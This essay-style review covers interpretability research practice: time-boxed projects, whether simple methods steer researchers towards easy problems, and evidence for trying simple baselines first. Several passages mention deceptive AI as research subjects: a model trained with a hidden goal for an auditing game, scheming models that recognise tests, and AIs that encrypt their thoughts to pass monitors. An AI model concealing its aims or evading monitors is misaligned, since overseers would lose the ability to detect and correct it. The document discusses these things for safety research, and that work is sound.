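Lab teams need their own rule for when to stop a project. Unlike fellows, who have to present something in the final week of their fellowship, a researcher at a lab can work on the same idea for a year, with each failed attempt leading to another. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has published a stopping rule to go with its order of methods. The researcher sets a time limit (a time-box) in advance and reviews the project when the time is up.

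### DeepMind's two-week limit

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* distinguishes focused projects from exploratory ones. A focused project starts with a proxy task, so the researcher can tell from the score whether anything is improving. An exploratory project starts with curiosity about something a model does and has no score at first. Time limits are mainly for exploratory projects, which could otherwise continue indefinitely.

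Before the time limit, the researcher can follow any lead without worrying about proxy tasks. The team still advises stopping at least once every few days to ask what the main idea is and which leads look most promising. At the end, the researcher looks for a proxy task that can show whether the findings are real, and may choose one that suits those findings. If a genuine effort turns up nothing, the researcher should try another approach or project.

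Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the DeepMind team supervised, found their proxy task this way. They were using SAEs to study hallucinations when they noticed latents that seemed to track whether the model could recall any facts about a person or thing. When they tested this by steering the model with the latents, it made up facts instead of answering "I don't know", or answered "I don't know" to simple questions. Many steering vectors could disrupt a model's answers like this, but the team found the result convincing because the search that identified these latents did not involve refusals.

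The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if it shows no promise. In his talk on the essay, Nanda called this target "aggressive" and said that most directions fail, so researchers need something that helps them find out quickly. The right time limit depends on how long and expensive the experiments are and how many people are on the project. The team cares less about the exact limit than about researchers setting one in advance and actually holding the review, ideally with someone from outside the project who isn't attached to the idea.

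A researcher who wants to continue without a proxy task should set a time limit for the extension too, and shouldn't extend more than once. If each period lasts two weeks, an idea gets at most four weeks without a proxy task. The team suggests switching to focused projects for a while after several rounds that validate nothing interesting, because these projects require less research taste and build skills that help with later exploration.

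As a compromise, the team often recommends that less experienced researchers pick a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days and then reconsider it. Its members did this when reading transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning. One tentative task was to find weird behaviour, and they found the model writing "My trust in reality is fading". Another was to look for signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. They could have replaced either task, but say they had been much less productive before they had a goal.

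### Shorter limits for newcomers

Nanda gives newcomers to interpretability stricter advice. He tells them to spend their first two to four weeks of research on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and to spend at least an hour after each project working out what went wrong. If they learn nothing in two hours, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can choose another problem.

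They then move on to sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each, they should drop the project by default and continue only if it seems truly promising. A few mildly encouraging results might satisfy the DeepMind team's test for signs of life, but wouldn't be enough to continue here.

Newcomers lose less by dropping a project, because they are doing it mainly to learn. Nanda finds that they often become convinced of an idea before they have learned to recognise bad ones. He thinks that pressing his fellows to give up on failing directions is one of the most valuable things he does for them. Someone without a mentor has to rely on the end of the sprint to prompt them to reconsider.

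### What other labs have said about reviews

OpenAI compares projects across the whole company. In the Core Memory podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen discusses ranking 300 internal research projects. Core Memory also says employees beg him for more GPUs.

Unlike with a time-box, a project that has shown early promise can still lose its GPUs under a ranking if a better project needs them, and a slow project can keep its GPUs if it ranks highly enough. Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, also discuss how to protect fundamental research inside a company that sells products, so OpenAI's research leaders are evidently aware that urgent work can crowd out slow work. But the ranking covers OpenAI's research in general, and its alignment teams may review their own projects differently.

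An early project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows why a review at the start isn't enough. The project was on adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and training the model on them. Redwood's Nate Thomas wrote that the organisation had reviewed the literature and discussed the proposal with experts at the beginning, but still made important mistakes. An outside commenter thought the problem was a good choice, but that Redwood could have realised much sooner that its approaches were unlikely to work.

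Changing direction can also harm employees. Other critics of Redwood complained of at least two unnecessarily disruptive changes, each of which led to several employees losing their jobs. They partly blamed a lack of senior researchers. A two-week review could make such changes less painful, because a team that drops an idea after two weeks hasn't yet hired people to work on it.

Some of the criticism that shapes projects is made outside formal reviews and never becomes public. Marks, who works at Anthropic, said he should probably write publicly about which applications of interpretability seem promising, instead of leaving his thoughts in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages".

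There is little public information that would help another team design a review, such as how often reviews end projects and how many of the abandoned ideas would have worked. A lab may hold weekly reviews without publishing anything about them.

### How many good ideas a short limit drops

The main risk of a short limit is that it ends good projects that are slow to show results. Suppose that a good direction first shows signs of life after an exponentially distributed time with a mean of μ weeks. This means that the chance of a first sign is the same every day, however long the researcher has already waited. The probability that a good direction shows nothing within T weeks is

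e^(−T/μ)

A two-week limit drops about 72% of good directions if the mean is six weeks, and about 14% if the mean is one week. Extending every project by two weeks would reduce these figures to 51% and 2%.

Losing a good direction matters less if the researcher has others to try. Suppose that a share g of new directions are good, that the rest never show any signs of life, and that each new direction takes s weeks to set up. The average number of weeks of work per success is then

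W = μ + (s + (1 − g)T) / (g(1 − e^(−T/μ)))

The first term is the time spent exploring good directions, including those the researcher drops too early. The second is the time spent on setup and on exploring bad directions. The table assumes that one direction in five is good and that each takes a week to set up.

| Time limit | Good directions dropped, mean of six weeks | Weeks per success, mean of six weeks | Good directions dropped, mean of one week | Weeks per success, mean of one week |
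|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 72% | 52 | 14% | 16 |
| 4 weeks | 51% | 49 | 2% | 22 |
| 6 weeks | 37% | 52 | 0.2% | 30 |
| 12 weeks | 14% | 67 | Almost none | 54 |

In this example, a time limit that is too long adds more work per success than one that is too short. In the slow field, where the mean is six weeks, a two-week limit drops most of the good directions but takes only about 6% more work per success than a four-week limit. In the fast field, a twelve-week limit takes more than three times as much work per success as a two-week limit.

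This depends on always having another equally promising direction. If a slow field has only three good directions, a researcher with a two-week limit will drop all three 37% of the time and have nothing comparable left to try.

The exponential distribution also favours short limits, because it allows a sign of life on the first day. But a two-week limit would always end a project that needs three weeks of programming before its first experiment. A team could start counting the time when the first experiment runs, though someone might then spend months on the programming.

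A review also provides less information in a slow field. If good directions take one week on average to show signs of promise, two weeks without any sign reduce the chance that a direction is good from 20% to 3%. If they take six weeks on average, the chance falls only to 15%.

### The case for slow research

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends much slower research. He wants to understand fully how neural networks work, and considers open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs". A commenter who agrees with him would call an approach promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if it feels very limited now. A reviewer who expected results within two weeks would probably end such research.

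But Gao also thinks that a field needs good feedback and that ambitious interpretability has it. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit (a set of parts that work together) containing more than 1,500 attention channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison isn't exact, because his team trains new models that are easier to interpret. Still, a reviewer could ask whether the circuits are getting simpler, even if a full explanation of a large model is many years away.

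*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the DeepMind essay with the story of Galileo. In June 1609, Galileo heard about a Dutch spyglass and built his own within days. He improved its magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the Senate doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, since Galileo had been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time for years. Bau agreed and added more about Galileo's interest in Copernicus's theory that the Earth orbits the Sun.

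Galileo's discovery is a good argument for studying questions with no obvious use. It is a weaker argument against short time limits, because he had a working telescope within days and sketched the Moon the same year. He could have passed a test like the DeepMind team's by predicting where Jupiter's moons would be the next night.

The DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years. A commenter on the team's essay asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work in that time. The team thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, so quick feedback is useful even if the goal is 20 years away.

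The DeepMind team concedes that short limits may sacrifice breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much to prioritize curiosity-driven research but agree that some of the field should do it. They defend the two-week limit mainly by arguing that researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas more often than they give up too early, though this is their impression and they give no figures. One example is their own SAE work in 2024, about which they have regrets.

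The team also says that people can treat the limit as a check-in. After two weeks, researchers who see progress or still have ideas may continue, as long as they decide to do so deliberately. This would save many of the slow directions in the example, but it is much less strict than allowing one extension without a proxy task. Someone attached to an idea can nearly always think of something else to try, so the less strict version depends heavily on the outsider at the review.

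The team accepts that the limit should be longer for research with slower feedback, such as developing new model architectures. It also points out that researchers can drop an approach without giving up on the problem. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue present in every training example, without changing the data. Several methods failed before they found that removing the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training worked. A two-week limit could have ended any of the failed attempts and still left them free to try the next.

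### Why Jack Lindsey's team can explore for longer

Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic works with fewer restrictions. The DeepMind team, which asked Lindsey to compare the two teams' approaches, says his team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries SAE latents, probes, steering and prefilling until it understands what is going on. Lindsey's team uses objective tasks mainly as a final check, as in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit.

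Christina Lu led a MATS project, which he supervised, that began with the question "What is the Assistant?" The Assistant is the character that a chat model plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then noticed that the first principal component, the direction along which their data varied most, seemed to represent the Assistant.

This gave the researchers something to measure. They could hold the model's activations at a high value along that direction and test whether the model resisted jailbreaks better and was less sycophantic, without becoming less capable. The DeepMind team thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start.

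A limit of two weeks plus one two-week extension might have ended this project just before the discovery. The DeepMind team chose it as an example because it succeeded, and doesn't say how many similar explorations found nothing, so the project shows that a strict limit can end good work but not how often this happens.

The DeepMind team gives two reasons why Lindsey's team can worry less about time limits. Lindsey and his colleagues are among the first people to study the internals of new Claude models and can use private data, such as transcripts from reinforcement learning, so they are likely to find something interesting. They also have excellent research taste, which helps them choose which leads to follow. The DeepMind team considers these good reasons to relax its rules, but doesn't expect them to apply to many of its readers.

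The earlier calculation supports the first reason. If 60% of directions are good instead of 20%, and the first sign still takes six weeks on average, a team needs about 17 weeks of work per success with either a two-week or a twelve-week limit. A four-week limit is still slightly better, at about 15 weeks, but the team loses little by exploring for longer.

Taste is harder to judge than access to new models, because researchers who are wrong about an idea can feel as sure as those who are right. A manager deciding whether to exempt a team could look at how its earlier explorations turned out, if someone has kept a record of the failures.

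## Whether easy methods steer researchers towards easy problems

A researcher can follow the simple-first norm and still spend years on a problem that doesn't matter. Some critics think much of the alignment field is doing this. They compare it to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them in the park. In their view, researchers need a way to control AI systems far more capable than people, but work on problems where progress is quick to see, such as those with a labelled dataset or a score to raise.

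### Why easy problems attract people

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who studies how minds form concepts, argues that most people in the field choose problems because those problems are easy, and that they should choose ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

He imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people would check is unreliable. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He has small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure whether his work has made AI safer.

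This can shift a whole field towards easy problems even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 50 newcomers start on easy problems and 50 on hard ones, and every six months 90% of the first group and 30% of the second have enough results to continue. After 18 months, about 36 people are still working on easy problems and one or two on hard ones. More frequent reviews, such as the two-week limits some teams use, could speed up the shift.

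Wentworth also thinks individual researchers turn away from hard problems. His third newcomer, Carol, realises that if an AI tampers with its sensors, people lose the feedback they need to correct it. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She may then say that the easier version will still help, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth expects that if someone refuted one of these reasons, she would find another.

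The essay explains this behaviour better than it shows how common it is. Wentworth assumes that most of the field works this way, and he acknowledges that the easy problems could still be the right ones. His account of flinching is also hard to test, because he can treat any reason a researcher gives as a rationalisation. One reviewer thought that much of what he criticises is people sensibly prioritising problems they can make progress on.

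Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and give them a community of their own. He doesn't propose changing the order in which anyone tries methods.

### Plans that leave out the hardest part

Wentworth refers readers to other work for the argument that researchers are missing the important problems, including *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people later became clever enough to invent birth control.

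Soares asks whether each of about a dozen plans would solve this problem if it succeeded. He thinks most of them assume the problem away or try to avoid it, though he warns that he may have misrepresented some of them. He doubts that Wentworth's research on concepts will work, but still counts it as a real attempt. He would be more hopeful if there were a hundred such attempts, each fairly independent of the others.

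He partly exempts interpretability, which he thinks deserves more effort. To solve the problem, though, interpretability tools would have to keep working after the sharp left turn and help people understand the AI well enough to direct it. The AI would also have to be built in a way that allowed this. In 2022 he thought researchers were aiming for easier targets. By his standard, Google DeepMind's later decision to stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks was a further step away from the hard problem.

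Soares doesn't object to simple methods as such. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were working on image classifiers that ask a person for a label when an image is ambiguous. Soares thought it would be embarrassing not to try this, but he didn't see how it would help anyone direct a much more capable system. Armstrong saw it as a step towards solving the larger problem. He replied that, after years of work, philosophy and mathematics had for now stopped producing the key insights, and that practical experiments were needed to generate new theory.

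### Choosing a method and choosing a problem

People who make the streetlight objection may mean that researchers use simple methods on problems that need better ones, or that the habit of using simple methods changes which problems researchers choose.

The simple-first norm addresses the worry about unsuitable methods, because a researcher whose simple method falls short moves on to another. But it doesn't help researchers judge whether a problem is worth solving. A researcher could try a prompt, then a probe, then a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a trivial problem and still follow the norm exactly.

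Trying simple methods first could affect which problems researchers choose, because a researcher used to getting results within two days may see a problem with no quick test as a dead end. Ranking problems by chance of success per day can go badly wrong because it assumes that every success is equally valuable. Suppose a 30-day project has a 60% chance of success and a 300-day project has a 5% chance. The short project has 120 times the chance of success per day, but if solving the longer problem would be 200 times as valuable, the longer project is the better choice. Researchers can estimate the days and the chance of success fairly well, but they may have little idea whether the longer problem is 200 times or 20 times as valuable.

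The DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose the problem before the method. They start with a "North Star", the safety goal they ultimately care about, and ask whether it really matters. They then find a proxy task, and choose a method last. If they follow this order, an easy method can't make an unimportant problem look important.

However, the team also considers how easy a problem is to study. For example, some future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but finds it hard to study productively because it is so unsure what the models will look like. Wentworth might call giving weight to ease searching under the streetlight, but researchers may learn nothing about even an important problem if they can't say what they are studying.

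The critics and the DeepMind team also have different impressions of what most researchers do. Wentworth thinks most of the field chooses easy problems, while the DeepMind team thinks most interpretability researchers follow their curiosity and should be more pragmatic. Neither gives figures. Both could be right, because slow, elaborate research driven by curiosity can still miss the problem Soares worries about. He also criticises people who study some local phenomenon in today's models that has little to do with that problem.

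### Ngo and Shah on partial measures

Richard Ngo, who asked readers to imagine Newton and Darwin planning for results within ten years, complained more broadly in a comment on the DeepMind essay that large parts of the field weren't trying to do work that could solve misalignment. His examples included model evaluations, forecasting, demonstrations of alarming behaviour and laws such as SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. He thought that most of the field was in effect writing a persuasive memo to politicians, and that pragmatic interpretability was another step in this direction.

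Ngo clarified this after objections from Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits with reaching many of its conclusions first. Ngo said that most of his complaint wasn't about the team, whose approach he considered significantly more principled than his other examples. He also regretted the word "marginalist", because it had combined two separate criticisms. One was that some people no longer try to make models more aligned and mainly hope to influence politics. The other was that people who do try mostly use engineering, while he wants more science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He thinks that if a scientific approach works, people will know in advance that it has.

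In Ngo's account, ambitious interpretability was science, while pragmatic interpretability is meant to be engineering but could become political persuasion. For example, research on stopping models from behaving differently during tests could become part of a method for fixing misaligned models, or it could mainly provide evidence to convince politicians and the heads of AI companies.

Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from work that Ngo would call engineering, which includes a great deal of academic science. He thinks that monitoring a model's chain of thought, or designing safeguards that work even if a model is misaligned, could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know beforehand that these measures were enough. Another participant didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought partial measures could greatly reduce the risk. A revolution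 in the field might reduce it further or just waste a lot of time.

Shah also argued that partial measures should be useful unless success or failure is already nearly certain. He pictures the chance of a good outcome as a logistic curve, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x stands for how well prepared the world is. If P is 50%, increasing x by 0.2 raises it to about 55%. If P is 1%, the same increase raises it only to about 1.2%. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain therefore has little reason to value small improvements. Shah had assumed that Ngo was this pessimistic, and was surprised to learn that he puts the chance of doom below 50%.

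Ngo doubts partial measures for a different reason. He often can't tell whether they help or do harm or, in terms of the curve, whether they increase or decrease x. He thinks research has to be principled to be reliably beneficial, and that relying on engineering means hoping to get lucky. Shah agrees that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expects the work as a whole to reduce the risk substantially. Using a simpler or more elaborate method wouldn't settle this disagreement.

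Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity can also do harm, since it was a main driver of AI progress and so helped create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when it began scaling up deep learning to improve measurable results. He admitted that it is easy to find a history that fits one's theory.

### Methods that may fail on later models

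The DeepMind team's shutdown study began with Gemini's written reasoning, but a model that concealed its reasoning might give researchers nothing useful to read. One researcher who discussed Marks's response to the SAE results thinks black-box methods can currently answer many questions about why a model did something, but may not always be enough. This researcher still wants people to try strong baselines in every new project, and to get excited about interpretability only when it explains something the baselines can't.

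In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao says many pragmatic approaches will definitely break eventually. He compares them to changing settings in a broken program until it runs again. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. One commenter said that using interpretability tools to improve a model gives the model an incentive to hide from them. Another warned that an AI might encrypt its thoughts and pass every test until it was too late.

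A researcher who follows the simple-first norm can switch methods when the simple one fails, but only if the failure is noticeable and another method is ready. A model that hides its plans could make a failed monitor look successful, because the monitor would stop finding anything. Developing another method also takes time. Suppose that an elaborate method takes four years to develop and the simple methods stop working in two. A team that starts on the elaborate method now will have no working method for two years, and waiting until the simple methods fail would extend that gap to four. This is a reason for some people to develop methods that aren't yet the best choice for any task.

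The DeepMind team expects that if dangerous AI arrives soon, it will look fairly similar to current language models. Even if it doesn't, the team thinks trying hard to understand the newest models is a fairly robust strategy. It also says that much existing interpretability work doesn't transfer well to new models either, so an elaborate method won't necessarily stay useful longer than prompting.

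Researchers can also make today's tasks more like future ones by forbidding some easy methods. For example, to imitate studying an AI whose answers people can't judge, the team suggests that researchers not look at a current model's outputs themselves, though they could show them to a weaker model. The researchers would still start with the simplest method allowed, but they couldn't rely on methods they expect to lose. This doesn't reproduce deliberate concealment, though, since the current model may not be trying to hide anything.

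### When nobody can label the behaviour

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He expects most of the value to come from the cases described earlier, where the problem is known but no data isolate it.

For instance, a model might answer questions with what it believes is true, or with what it predicts the person asking believes. If the person knows the answer, both methods produce the same reply, so researchers can't tell from the reply which one the model used. If the person is wrong, they will label the false reply as correct. A probe trained on these labels could learn to detect agreement with people instead of honesty.

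The participant who doubted that such cases would arise might suggest collecting questions that experts can answer but most people get wrong. That would isolate the difference on those questions, and a linear probe might then be enough. It wouldn't help with questions that no expert can answer, unless what the model or probe learned from the experts' questions also applied to them. How much the missing data matters depends partly on how often people rely on answers that nobody can check.

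An interpretability method would still have to find the right mechanism without labels. Marks became less confident that his team's SHIFT method would do this on harder cases after a simple method, deleting gendered words, also worked well. He still believes that interpretability could solve this kind of problem and that almost no other technique could.

### When a proxy task drifts from its goal

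A proxy task can lead researchers back to an easy problem even after they have chosen an important one. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

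Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies told by a model, which wrote an admission before 95 of them. A text search for admissions catches 95% of the lies, while a more elaborate detector catches 80%, whether or not the model wrote an admission. A researcher who tries the text search first has a good reason to stop there. But if a later model writes admissions before only 5 of every 100 lies, the text search catches 5% and the other detector still catches 80%. The researcher could have discovered the text search's weakness by testing both methods on lies without admissions, but would have needed more than the five in the benchmark.

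Something similar may have happened when researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to find it. The DeepMind team notes that the data given to the investigators included a small fraction of obviously suspicious training documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, and the team is very unsure whether this would work on a real hidden goal. Marks, by contrast, took the success of text search to show that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. Text search is an excellent method if real hidden goals leave similar documents behind, but otherwise it did well because of a flaw in the proxy task.

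The team tells researchers to keep asking how their proxy could differ from the real goal, to test on different data, and to replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. It chose the word "proxy" partly to remind people that the task isn't the goal. But to notice that a proxy no longer tracks the goal, a researcher needs some other evidence about the goal, and there may be very little evidence for systems that don't exist yet.

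*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that the focus on proxy tasks also discourages understanding. Its author worries that only improving a chosen score will end up counting as progress, even when researchers have learned something about a model. Methods that use a model's internals take more work than black-box methods but still have to beat them, so the ones that survive will be those that improve a score, whether or not they explain anything. The author wants researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving the score.

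The DeepMind team doesn't require an explanation to beat a baseline, so its approach still allows research aimed at understanding. The critique is more convincing about incentives, because a higher score is easier to recognise than a better explanation. Its main example is natural language autoencoders. The author fears they will fail because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words, and because their descriptions may be false. But Anthropic has already used one to find faulty training data, so a method can be useful before anyone fully understands how it works.

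### The case for full understanding

To defend the attempt to understand neural networks completely, Gao compares it to using a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing at each step. Without one, programmers add commands that print a few values, run the program and guess what went wrong. They learn only a little from each run. With a debugger, they may suddenly discover several wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making.

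He thinks this would help most when two explanations predict the same outside behaviour. A model that is scheming, or hiding its real aims, might behave just like an honest one in every test. Changing the environment to separate two motives, as in the shutdown study, would work less well on a model that recognised each new environment as a test and adjusted its behaviour.

Gao proposes strict ways to measure progress. Researchers can write an explanation of when some feature of a model is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real activations with the predicted ones. If the explanation is good, the model should perform as well as before. They can similarly test whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker tests. He admits that this discourages people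 from adopting stricter tests, because a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an older one.

A sceptic could conclude from those zeros that full understanding is impossible. Gao accepts that it might be, but thinks researchers should take on risky projects that would achieve a lot if they succeeded. He hopes they will first build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2.

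One commenter on his post argues that people can't fully understand an AI, because it absorbs more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, someone would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. Researchers could settle for better explanations than pragmatic methods provide, but the commenter doubts that this would still count as ambitious. Understanding networks is also difficult in practice, for instance because they compensate when someone removes a part. The commenter still wants ambitious research to continue, since it seems more likely to apply to very different systems in the future.

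*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that only ambitious work could transform the situation, perhaps by guaranteeing that an AI honestly reports its beliefs. It asks whether pragmatic interpretability just makes existing strategies work better. Shah would probably agree that it does, since he thinks those strategies could prevent a catastrophe. Someone who thinks all those strategies will fail against a much more capable AI has more reason to pursue full understanding.

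Some evidence suggests that studying how networks work can have unexpected benefits. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford describes how Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method in 2013 to find a record-setting image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of model. These researchers benefited from partial understanding, so their success doesn't show that complete understanding is possible or necessary. They also made AI more capable, which doesn't necessarily make it safer. Soares supported interpretability but feared that people would use it to build more powerful systems long before it was good enough to control them.

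## What evidence shows that the norm saves effort

Even on an important problem, trying simple methods first is worthwhile only if it saves more time than the extra tests take. To find out whether it does, someone would have to compare similar projects that did and didn't try simple methods first, and check whether those that did reached a correct result sooner or spent fewer months on methods they later abandoned. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for alignment or machine learning, though a small one could easily have escaped notice.

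Reviewers have checked whether papers report baselines, which is easier than measuring whether trying simple methods first saves effort. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a systematic review of machine-learning papers, found that the vast majority neither reported nor cited an uninformed baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer. But researchers may run a baseline early and leave it out of the paper, so a missing baseline doesn't mean anyone wasted time.

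| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of projects | How much time the norm saves | Apparently nobody has run one | None yet |
| Observational comparison of projects | Whether projects that start simply finish sooner | Apparently nobody has published one, and better researchers might do both | None yet |
| Survey of many published methods | How often a quick method would have matched them | Researchers might have continued anyway | Moderate, but from other sciences |
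| Single case of a simple method catching up | That an early test could have changed a decision | People publish the striking cases | Weak |
| Testimony | What experienced researchers think saved them time | Hindsight, and other changes made at the same time | Weak |

### What teams remember

DeepMind's interpretability team thinks it would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had measured sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on practical tasks, but it reached this view after learning how the work turned out. The team's shutdown study needed only prompts and some reading, but nobody did a white-box study for comparison. Steinhardt's faster pace and participants' high ratings of Nanda's exploration phase could have had other causes.

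Testimony also tends to include only one kind of mistake. A team that spends a year on an elaborate method and then finds that a linear probe works better knows it made a mistake, but a team that stops at the probe may never learn that it missed a better method. Regrets about starting with something too complicated will therefore be more common than regrets about stopping too early, even if both mistakes happen equally often.

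### Simple methods that caught up later

In the exchange about DeepMind's SAE results, Marks listed several tasks where SAEs had seemed to be the best option but a simple method later turned out to work well. One was Anthropic's auditing game, the exercise with the hidden goal. Semantic search, which finds passages similar in meaning to a query, proved to be a good baseline there.

This is a good reason to try search early in an audit if the investigators have the training data. But Marks gives no figures for how much time an early search would have saved.

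Another of his examples was SHIFT, which his team had tested on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a linear probe to distinguish nurses from professors on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. The probe learned to rely on gender and did badly on test data without this pattern. With SHIFT, a person inspects the SAE latents that most affect the probe and removes those unrelated to the task.

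*SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* compares SHIFT with deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training data. All the results below are for Pythia-70M, a small language model. "Worst group" means the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier did worst.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unbiased test data | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
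| Trained on the biased data | 63% | – |
| SHIFT, removing 55 latents | 88.5% | 76% |
| SHIFT, removing only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, removing only the other 45 latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT, followed by more training | 93% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on unbiased data | 93% | – |

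The embedding latents are taken from before the model combines each token with its context, so they can detect a word like "she" but not a more abstract idea of gender. Since removing just these 10 latents achieved most of the improvement, SHIFT was doing something close to deleting words.

Deleting words took far less work than SHIFT, but it wasn't better in every comparison. At layer 4, where SHIFT's developers had placed their probe, deleting words did worse than SHIFT followed by more training. The method also requires someone to know already that gender is the problem, while a person inspecting latents might discover this.

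According to the post, the dataset was too easy; it doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. If the developers had tried deleting words first, they might have kept SHIFT and looked for a harder task. The early test would then have given them better evidence but might not have saved them time. It could have saved time for others who wanted to use the same dataset. But the post came out only after Anthropic's paper on the auditing game, although its results dated from December, so nobody relying on public results could have used them in between.

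### A comparison that few people noticed

Fellows in the summer 2023 MATS cohort, mentored by Dan Hendrycks, ran a comparison that could have saved other people effort. In *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, they looked for a direction in the activations of Llama-2-7b-chat that represented how pleasant a situation is. Their dataset had pairs of sentences, such as forgetting to wear a mask at a nursing home and forgetting to wear one at a pet store, with the more pleasant one labeled.

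They compared six ways of finding the direction, with random directions as a control. The simplest, which needed no training data, subtracted the model's activations for "Hate" from its activations for "Love".

A linear probe was the best classifier, choosing the more pleasant sentence about 83% of the time. The direction from "Love" and "Hate" reached about 78%, and even random directions reached about 60% in later layers. To test steering, the fellows added each direction to the activations while the model continued a text, and a second model rated how positive the result was. Most directions worked, but the probe's direction did significantly worse than the others in later layers.

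The hardest test was to remove the concept. For a direction v of length 1, the fellows changed each activation h to

h′ = h − (h·v) v

which leaves nothing along v. They then trained a new classifier on separate data to see whether it could still tell which sentence was more pleasant. Removing the probe's direction, or the one from "Love" and "Hate", made no visible difference. Removing the difference between the two groups' average activations worked about as well as LEACE, a specialised method for erasing concepts.

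A researcher who had tested only classification would have chosen the probe, which was wrong for the other two tasks. Trying a simple method first is therefore informative only if the test resembles how the method will be used.

These results appeared only in the forum post and as a figure in a larger paper, *Representation Engineering*. In a comment under DeepMind's SAE results, a member of the 2023 group wrote that the group's results should probably have received more attention, perhaps as a separate paper. In January 2025, a larger comparison, AXBENCH, found the same gap between detecting and steering.

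Some people may have tried to steer with a probe's direction in the meantime, but nobody knows how many. The post was public and mentioned an earlier study with a similar finding, so the information was available to anyone who looked, but a baseline saves effort only for people who hear about it.

### How often a quick baseline is enough

Individual cases can't show how often an early test would succeed, because people rarely write about a simple method that lost as expected. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, estimated this for deep learning in the physical and life sciences. They chose 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals without looking at any baseline results. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5, then wrote a program for each task that could run for at most 30 minutes on CPUs alone.

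They measured how much of the published model's advantage the quick program recovered:

s = (M_quick − M_trivial) / (M_published − M_trivial)

M is a score, and the trivial predictor always follows a fixed rule, such as giving the average answer. If the trivial predictor is right 50% of the time, the published model 90% and the quick program 88%, then s is 0.95. The researchers ran five attempts per task and took the median, which matched or beat the published model on 12 of the 36 tasks. The typical task had an s of 0.955.

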